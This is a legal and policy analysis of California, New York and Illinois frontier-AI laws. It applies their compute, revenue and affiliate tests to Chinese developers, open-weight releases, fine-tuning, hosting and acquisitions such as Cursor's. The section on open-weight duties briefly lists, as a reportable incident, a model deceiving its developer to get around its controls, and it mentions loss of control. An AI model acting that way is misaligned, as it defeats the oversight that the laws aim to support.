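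MiniMax depends most on foreign customers, who provided 73% of its revenue in 2025, compared with 9.8% for Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. ByteDance may depend on them least. Its chatbot, Doubao, has about 380 million monthly users, but it is a Chinese-language product for the Chinese market. If ByteDance keeps its largest models in China, New York's in-state clause would exclude them whatever their size.

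The table shows where each company probably stands in 2026. The last column assumes that the states lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 for all developers and kept the revenue test.

| Developer | Training compute of its largest documented model | Latest revenue figure | Main routes to US users | At 10^26 | At 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Perhaps 2 × 10^25 (Qwen3.8-Max) | Far above $500 million | Business customers, downloads | Probably no duties | Probably full duties |
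| ByteDance | Unknown | $186 billion in 2025 (estimate) | Unclear | Unknown | Full duties if it has a model above the line and a link to the state |
| Tencent | Unknown | Far above $500 million | OpenRouter | Unknown | Full duties if it has a model above the line |
| DeepSeek | About 10^25 (V4-Pro) | Run rate of $500 million to $1 billion in 2026 | Own service, other hosts, downloads | No duties | Probably covered; the level depends on High-Flyer |
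| Moonshot | About 2 × 10^25 or more (K3) | Run rate of about $1 billion in 2026 | Own service, other hosts, downloads | Probably no duties | Probably lighter duties |
| Z.ai | Unknown, probably below 10^26 | $104.8 million in 2025 | OpenRouter, other hosts, downloads | Probably no duties | Lighter duties if above the line |
| MiniMax | Unknown, probably below 10^26 | $53 million in nine months of 2025 | Own apps and services | Probably no duties | Lighter duties if above the line |

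The compute test excludes DeepSeek today, and almost certainly Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. It probably also excludes Alibaba, which has enough revenue for the full duties and many American customers. The revenue test excludes no developer under the current laws, because a frontier developer with low revenue still has the lighter duties.

That would change if a state applied the 10^25 threshold only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Moonshot would probably have had no duties in 2026 because its 2025 revenue was low, even though K3 is very likely above the compute threshold. Z.ai could go from no duties in 2026 to full duties in 2027 without training a larger model.

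### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

DeepSeek's revenue is harder to determine because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund firm that first funded DeepSeek. If Liang controls both companies, they are affiliates, because the laws' definition includes companies "under common control." High-Flyer's revenue would then count toward the $500 million threshold for DeepSeek, even though High-Flyer sells no AI.

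Common control depends on who can direct each company now, so High-Flyer's early funding does not by itself prove it. If Liang has most of the votes in both companies, he clearly controls both. If new investors reduced his share of DeepSeek's votes to 40% but he could still appoint most of its directors, he would probably still control it. He probably would not control it with 15% of the votes and no special rights. China Money Network reports that DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, and a prospectus would normally identify any controlling shareholder.

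Even if the two companies are affiliates, a hedge fund firm's gross revenue is not obvious. Such firms usually earn a yearly fee on the money they manage and a share of the profits. Take a firm that manages $8 billion and charges 1% plus 20% of profits:

| Investment return for the year | Yearly fee | Share of profits | Firm's revenue | Investors' gain before fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 million | $160 million | $240 million | $800 million |
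| 30% | $80 million | $480 million | $560 million | $2.4 billion |

If High-Flyer had numbers like these, a good year in the stock market could make DeepSeek a large frontier developer under a 10^25 threshold, and a mediocre year could end that status. But DeepSeek would qualify even in the mediocre year if it earned $300 million itself, because the combined total would be $540 million.

A state might also try to count the investors' gains. High-Flyer decides what its funds buy and sell, so it arguably controls them, which would make the funds affiliates too. Gains on shares probably don't count as gross revenue, but the laws don't define that term, and gains are the main income of a fund that exists to trade.

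None of this affects DeepSeek while its models stay below 10^26, even if High-Flyer earns $10 billion.

### Alibaba's stake in Moonshot

Fortune reported in April that Alibaba is one of Moonshot's investors. Counting Alibaba's revenue would put Moonshot far above $500 million, but a minority investor is an affiliate only if it has control, so Alibaba's revenue probably doesn't count. High-Flyer's revenue does count toward DeepSeek's total if Liang runs both companies, however little High-Flyer invested.

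The terms of Alibaba's investment could change whether it counts as controlling Moonshot. A right to choose most of Moonshot's directors would probably amount to control, but ordinary investor protections, such as a veto over selling the company, probably would not. Renting computers from Alibaba would not either, because it makes Moonshot dependent on Alibaba as a supplier without letting Alibaba run the company.

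Moonshot's growth makes it less likely that Alibaba will control the company, unless Alibaba keeps buying shares. 鞭牛士Bianews reports that Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August 2026. When a company raises money by selling new shares, existing investors' percentages fall. If the new shares made up a fifth of the total after the sale, an investor with 30% who bought none of them would have 24%.

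### State-run institutes

The Chinese government runs or funds some institutes that do AI research, and New York's law may not apply to them. The New York State Senate's text defines a "person" with a list of individuals, companies, corporations and similar bodies that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization." Only a person can be a frontier developer, so a laboratory inside a Chinese ministry is not one, even if it uses 10^27 operations to train a model that New Yorkers download.

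It is less clear whether the list includes state-owned companies. It names corporations, which suggests that a corporation's owner doesn't matter. But the words "any other nongovernmental organization" imply that everything earlier on the list is nongovernmental too, which would exclude a corporation that the state owns and runs. The first reading seems better for a company that sells products like any other business, and the second for an institute with a government budget, government-appointed leaders and no customers. SB 53 doesn't define "person," so such an institute would have to look for an exemption elsewhere in California law.

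Rhodium Group found that state funds and related institutions supplied about a quarter of direct investment in China's AI industry in 2026, according to 鞭牛士Bianews, but state investment alone does not turn a private company into a government body.

Chinese government control could even increase a developer's duties. The definition of an affiliate covers companies under common control but does not require whoever controls them to be a "person." If the Chinese government controls both a small AI developer and a large bank, the two are affiliates under the literal wording, and the bank's revenue would make the AI company a large developer. A court might well refuse to combine thousands of unrelated state companies, but the definition sets no clear limit on which companies to combine.

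Federal law also protects foreign governments and their agencies from many lawsuits in American courts. The protection generally does not cover commercial activity, so it would help an institute that does only research more than one that sells access to its models.

### Frameworks, registration and enforcement

If a Chinese developer accepted that these laws covered it, it would have to show this publicly, through a transparency report, a safety framework or an entry on New York's list. Large developers have until January 1, 2027, to register, so a company's absence from the list in December 2026 is not yet evidence that it has broken the law.

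A general safety policy is weaker evidence, because companies publish such policies for customers, investors and their own governments. Publishing one doesn't make a company a frontier developer. DeepSeek would not violate SB 53 by failing to publish a framework unless it had trained, or started to train, a larger model than V4-Pro.

In 2026, only California could fine anyone, and it could fine only large frontier developers. Of the seven companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent clearly had enough revenue in 2025, but California would still have had to prove that one of them had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek could have been fined only if it had such a model and High-Flyer's revenue counted toward the revenue test.

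Some states have barred DeepSeek from official networks. Those bans restrict what government employees may use, and a state can impose them on any software it distrusts without showing how much compute or revenue the developer has.

### How much the gap matters

The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best public American one, according to the latest measurements. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to track progress over time. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the intervening 29 days. K3.1 Pro's score was then 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2.

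Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. *DeepSeek-V4* puts V4-Pro three to six months behind on reasoning. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer than his figures.

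This gap arguably leaves very capable models without safeguards. K3.1 Pro is good at software security work, and because its weights are public, Moonshot can't stop someone from removing its refusals. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) considers Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A company that only hosts either model in New York has no duties under the RAISE Act, so perhaps nobody in the chain has to report an incident.

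The other reading is that the laws are meant for the frontier, and these companies are behind it. An American developer has usually had a model at a given level for months before a Chinese model reaches it. If the American model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the state already has a report on the risks of such abilities, and companies have had some time to fix the weaknesses that the model can find.

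The second reading is convincing for new kinds of danger but much less so for safeguards. A report on Claude Fable 5.1 may help California understand what a model as capable as K3.1 Pro can do, but it contains nothing about how Moonshot tested its model or how easily a user can remove the model's protections. Three months is also a short time to prepare, particularly for hospitals and water companies that can take longer than that to update their software. And a model's help in building a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a better model exists.

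But coverage would achieve less than the first reading suggests. If K3 had been a frontier model in 2026, Moonshot would probably have had only the lighter duties because its 2025 revenue was low. Under those duties, it would not have had to publish a risk assessment, and California could not have fined it under SB 53 for failing to comply. Much of what a smaller developer must put in a transparency report already appears in ordinary product announcements. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, for instance, describes the model's size, its abilities and where to use it.

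## Small developers, open-weight releases and modified models

The three laws don't cover DeepSeek or Moonshot today, because their models were trained with too little compute. Both companies publish their models' weights, but none of the laws exempts open-weight models. New York's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software," and people can generally modify or copy a model only if they have its weights. California and Illinois use the same words. New York's only exemptions are for university research and Empire AI, and California's law mentions the open-source community only as a group to consult about the definitions.

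In all three states, giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it. Illinois adds "researching" to those purposes, so a laboratory could send its weights to 20 universities for study without deploying the model under Illinois law. It would have a weaker case if it posted the weights publicly under a "research only" license, because it could not ensure that strangers used them for research.

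Some duties don't suit open-weight models well. A large developer's safety framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, which no longer matters once anyone can download them. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident also hardly apply to a downloaded copy. One is unauthorized access to or modification of the weights that injures someone, but an open license usually authorizes both. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but the developer has no controls on someone else's computer. The developer must still report the remaining two, a loss of control that injures someone and harm from a catastrophic risk, but it may never hear about them.

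The laws exclude risks from information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk by pointing out that someone else's open-weight model already gives the same information.

### Four combinations of compute and revenue

| | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Model above 10^26 operations | Lighter duties. No publicly known example | Full duties. Anthropic, very probably |
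| All models at or below 10^26 | No duties. Moonshot in 2026, probably | No duties. Alibaba, probably |

Few companies could train a model with 10^26 operations and still fall below the revenue threshold, because a company that can pay for such a run usually has large sales or belongs to a group that does. The most likely exception is a well-funded laboratory that trains a large model before it has much to sell, or one whose sales have only recently begun to grow quickly.

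### Duties without fines

Suppose a startup with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. In each state, once its law is in force, the startup must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The transparency report takes little work. A model card, the description developers normally publish with a model, is enough if it contains the seven basic facts required. But the startup has to publish the report on its own website, so a card that exists only on Hugging Face might not comply.

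The attorneys general can't fine the startup under any of these laws for neglecting those duties:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the attorney general can fine | Large frontier developers only | Large frontier developers only | Large frontier developers only |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
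| Protection for a small developer's safety staff | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Can those employees sue under the act? | Yes | No | No |

MultiState notes that New York's final act omits whistleblower protections. Illinois prohibits retaliation by any frontier developer, but does not include it among the violations that lead to fines. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms that the act also gives no private right to sue. An employee the startup fired for raising a warning would need to rely on Illinois's older Whistleblower Act.

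In California, once an employee shows that a warning they gave contributed to their firing, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post that criticized the bill before Newsom signed it, warned that an employee could block a dismissal for months on thin evidence. A court that finds "reasonable cause" can order the company to keep the employee, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A small company does face this risk, though only employees responsible for critical safety risks can use the provision, and a startup may have two or three of them.

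Law firms' summaries sometimes confuse the duties of large frontier developers with those of all frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* describes the 15-day incident deadline as a duty of large developers, but the statute applies it to every frontier developer. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) states the deadline's scope correctly but advises all frontier developers to set up anonymous reporting channels, which the statute requires only of large ones.

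Most startups would probably comply, since the duties cost little. But a startup that wanted to hide an embarrassing incident would risk much less than a large company. California and Illinois also encourage, but do not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Suppose company A trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Company B downloads them and trains the model further on legal documents, using 10^24 operations:

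1.5 × 10^26 + 10^24 = 1.51 × 10^26

B's version is a frontier model because the compute test is cumulative. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the same interpretation. But B is not a frontier developer in California or New York. Both states require that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, and B has used 1% of the threshold amount.

*More on SB 53* stated that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations, and a reader asked why the original training run would not count toward their total. The original run helps determine whether the *model* qualifies, while whether someone is a developer depends on the computing power that *person* used. The reader has an argument, because the developer definition refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the original run. But B used A's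 weights, not A's computing power. The reader's interpretation would also cover any hobbyist who fine-tunes A's model, although legislators wanted to spare smaller companies.

Illinois has the same thresholds but defines the developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications." B is covered if that phrase describes all the compute behind the finished model, but not if it describes only B's own training. The narrower reading is more natural and avoids the problem of the hobbyist. But Illinois legislators could have copied California's clearer wording and did not, so B has more reason to worry in Illinois than in California.

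| B's own training | A's original run | Finished model | B in California and New York | B in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.51 × 10^26 | Not a frontier developer | Probably not |
| 4 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 | Not a frontier developer | Probably not |
| 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Not a frontier developer | Probably not |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

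SB 1047 would have covered B in the second row, because the bill's fine-tuning threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations. In the third row, as with the two sister companies described earlier, neither company has used 10^26 operations, so nobody has to report incidents involving the finished model. Unlike the sister companies, A and B are unrelated, and B does not act in concert with A just by downloading its weights, so New York and Illinois probably could not combine A's and B's compute.

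*More on SB 53* also considers whether A would have to publish a new transparency report whenever someone like B substantially modified its model. A almost certainly would not, because the duty falls on a frontier developer that deploys the modified version, and here B deploys it.

It is less clear whether A must report incidents involving B's version. A must report incidents involving "its frontier models," which could include B's version because it contains nearly all of A's work. When Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she wrote that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of its knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That suggests she expected companies like A to report. The March 2026 amendment does not contain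 that statement, so A's safest course is to report what it knows.

### Cursor's Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5, a coding model that Cursor released in May 2026, is a real example. Cursor started with the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It then trained the model on a large dataset of code and used reinforcement learning on simulated coding work, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor put 85% of the compute budget into this extra training.

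A rough estimate of the total is possible. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the model behind K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026), and K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24

If training K2 was the other 15%, Composer 2.5 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in all, of which Cursor used 1.7 × 10^25. The real figures are higher because Moonshot trained K2 further to make K2.5. But the total would reach 10^26 only if K2.5 had taken 1.5 × 10^25 operations, five times the estimate for K2. So Composer 2.5 is probably not a frontier model, and Cursor had no duties because of it.

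Cursor's work on the previous version, Composer 2, does not change this. Cursor built both versions from the same K2.5 weights, so the compute it used on Composer 2 did not go into Composer 2.5.

A larger version might still not be covered. A foundation model must be "designed for generality of output," and *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes turning a general-purpose model into a coding specialist. Cursor could argue that the result is no longer a foundation model, whatever its size. That argument would be stronger for a model that only reads X-rays than for one that can write almost any program.

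Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the model was built on Kimi after users found references to it. Even if Composer 2 had been a frontier model, the state laws would not have required Cursor to disclose this, because the basic transparency report does not have to name the model a developer started from.

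*More on SB 53* predicted that large companies would commonly customize someone else's model and so stay outside the law. Cursor roughly fits this prediction, because it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 and had annualized revenue of $2 billion by February 2026, according to VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*.

### Companies that only host a model

Suppose company C downloads A's model and sells access to it without training it further. C is not a frontier developer, however many customers it has, because the laws count only the compute used for training. If the model uses 200 billion parameters per token, C will perform 10^26 operations after processing about 250 trillion tokens, but none of them count. Hosts often compress a model by rounding its weights, which takes too little compute to make C a frontier developer.

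Some hosts also rent out computers for training. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Moonshot that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, which offers both hosting and reinforcement learning. Fireworks supplies the chips, but Cursor decides what to train and why, so the compute should count as Cursor's. Otherwise every cloud company would be the developer of its customers' models, and nothing in the three laws suggests that legislators wanted this.

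### When a large company buys a small laboratory

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, according to Cursor (2026). Moon (2026) reported a price of $60 billion.

The purchase did not by itself make Cursor a frontier developer, because the laws do not combine affiliates' compute. Cursor would have no duties under them if it had trained only models the size of Composer 2.5, even if another SpaceX company had trained a model with 10^27 operations.

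Joint training could change that. Cursor said in its description of Composer 2.5 that it was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, using ten times the total compute. Ten times 2 × 10^25 is 2 × 10^26, twice the threshold. The work began before the sale closed, and *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the companies were about to release a joint model. In California, Cursor's status depends on how much of the compute it used itself. New York and Illinois could treat the two companies, acting in concert, as one person.

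If Cursor is a frontier developer, it will almost certainly be a large frontier developer in 2027. SpaceX's revenue will count by then, even if the laws consider only the affiliates Cursor had in the preceding year. Cursor could also qualify without SpaceX, since with revenue of $2 billion a year it would pass $500 million in a little over three months.

A purchase has more immediate effects on a laboratory that already has a frontier model. Suppose a group with $10 billion in revenue buys such a laboratory on December 1, 2028. If the buyer's revenue counts at once, the laboratory needs a published safety framework that day. It also needs disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois if it develops, deploys or operates the model there. Only Illinois's audit rule allows extra time. It gives the laboratory 90 days, so the requirement to hire auditors every year begins on March 1, 2029.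 If the buyer's revenue counts only from the new year, these dates become January 1 and April 1, 2029.

A large company could avoid most of this by hiring the laboratory's staff and licensing its model instead of buying the laboratory. The two companies would not be affiliates, and the large company would become a frontier developer only when its new staff started training a frontier model. But a $600 million license fee would probably make the laboratory a large frontier developer the following year.

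### Should small developers have lighter duties?

One argument for exempting small developers is that compliance would take a larger share of their revenue. If a safety framework, quarterly summaries and an audit cost $2 million a year, a company with $40 million in sales would spend 5% of its revenue on them, while one with $500 million would spend 0.4%. That difference helps large companies keep their lead. *More on SB 53* accepts this as a practical argument for the exemption, although its author thinks the bill's costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size.

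Another reason to exempt small developers is to protect research. Outside scientists can study published weights without asking the developer for permission, and a small laboratory facing expensive duties might decide not to publish. But a revenue test protects research only when the developer's revenue is below the threshold. A private university with a hospital can take in billions of dollars a year, and SB 53 has no exemption for universities, so such a university would have the full duties in California if it trained a frontier model.

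*More on SB 53* also argues against the exemption. A frontier model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it," and a sudden increase in duties at $500 million in revenue could discourage companies from growing past that point. The post gives the example of France, where extra rules begin at 50 employees. It also cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, most of which do not develop AI. The revenue test gives them some reason to license a frontier model instead of training one.

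The compute test already excludes nearly every small company, which weakens the cost argument. A startup that can spend $100 million on a training run can usually afford another $2 million for safety paperwork. The exemption will matter more if cheaper chips let companies with much less money afford such runs.

Open weights strengthen the case against the exemption. If a small company keeps its model on its own servers, a state can wait until the company grows before requiring more of it, because the company can still fix or withdraw the model. Waiting doesn't work once the weights are public. Suppose a laboratory with $40 million in revenue publishes a frontier model in March 2027 and earns $600 million that year. In 2028 it must write a safety framework that covers the model, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. If the laboratory shuts down instead of growing,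 nobody has any duties for those copies.

Full duties might not have stopped the release, but the required summary of the laboratory's risk assessments would have given hospitals and software companies some warning on the day the weights came out.

States could require that summary from any frontier developer that publishes weights, whatever its revenue, while still requiring audits and quarterly summaries only from large companies. With the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the change would affect almost no developers today. It would matter much more if the threshold fell to 10^25, because laboratories like Moonshot would then have to assess the risks of their new models before publishing the weights.
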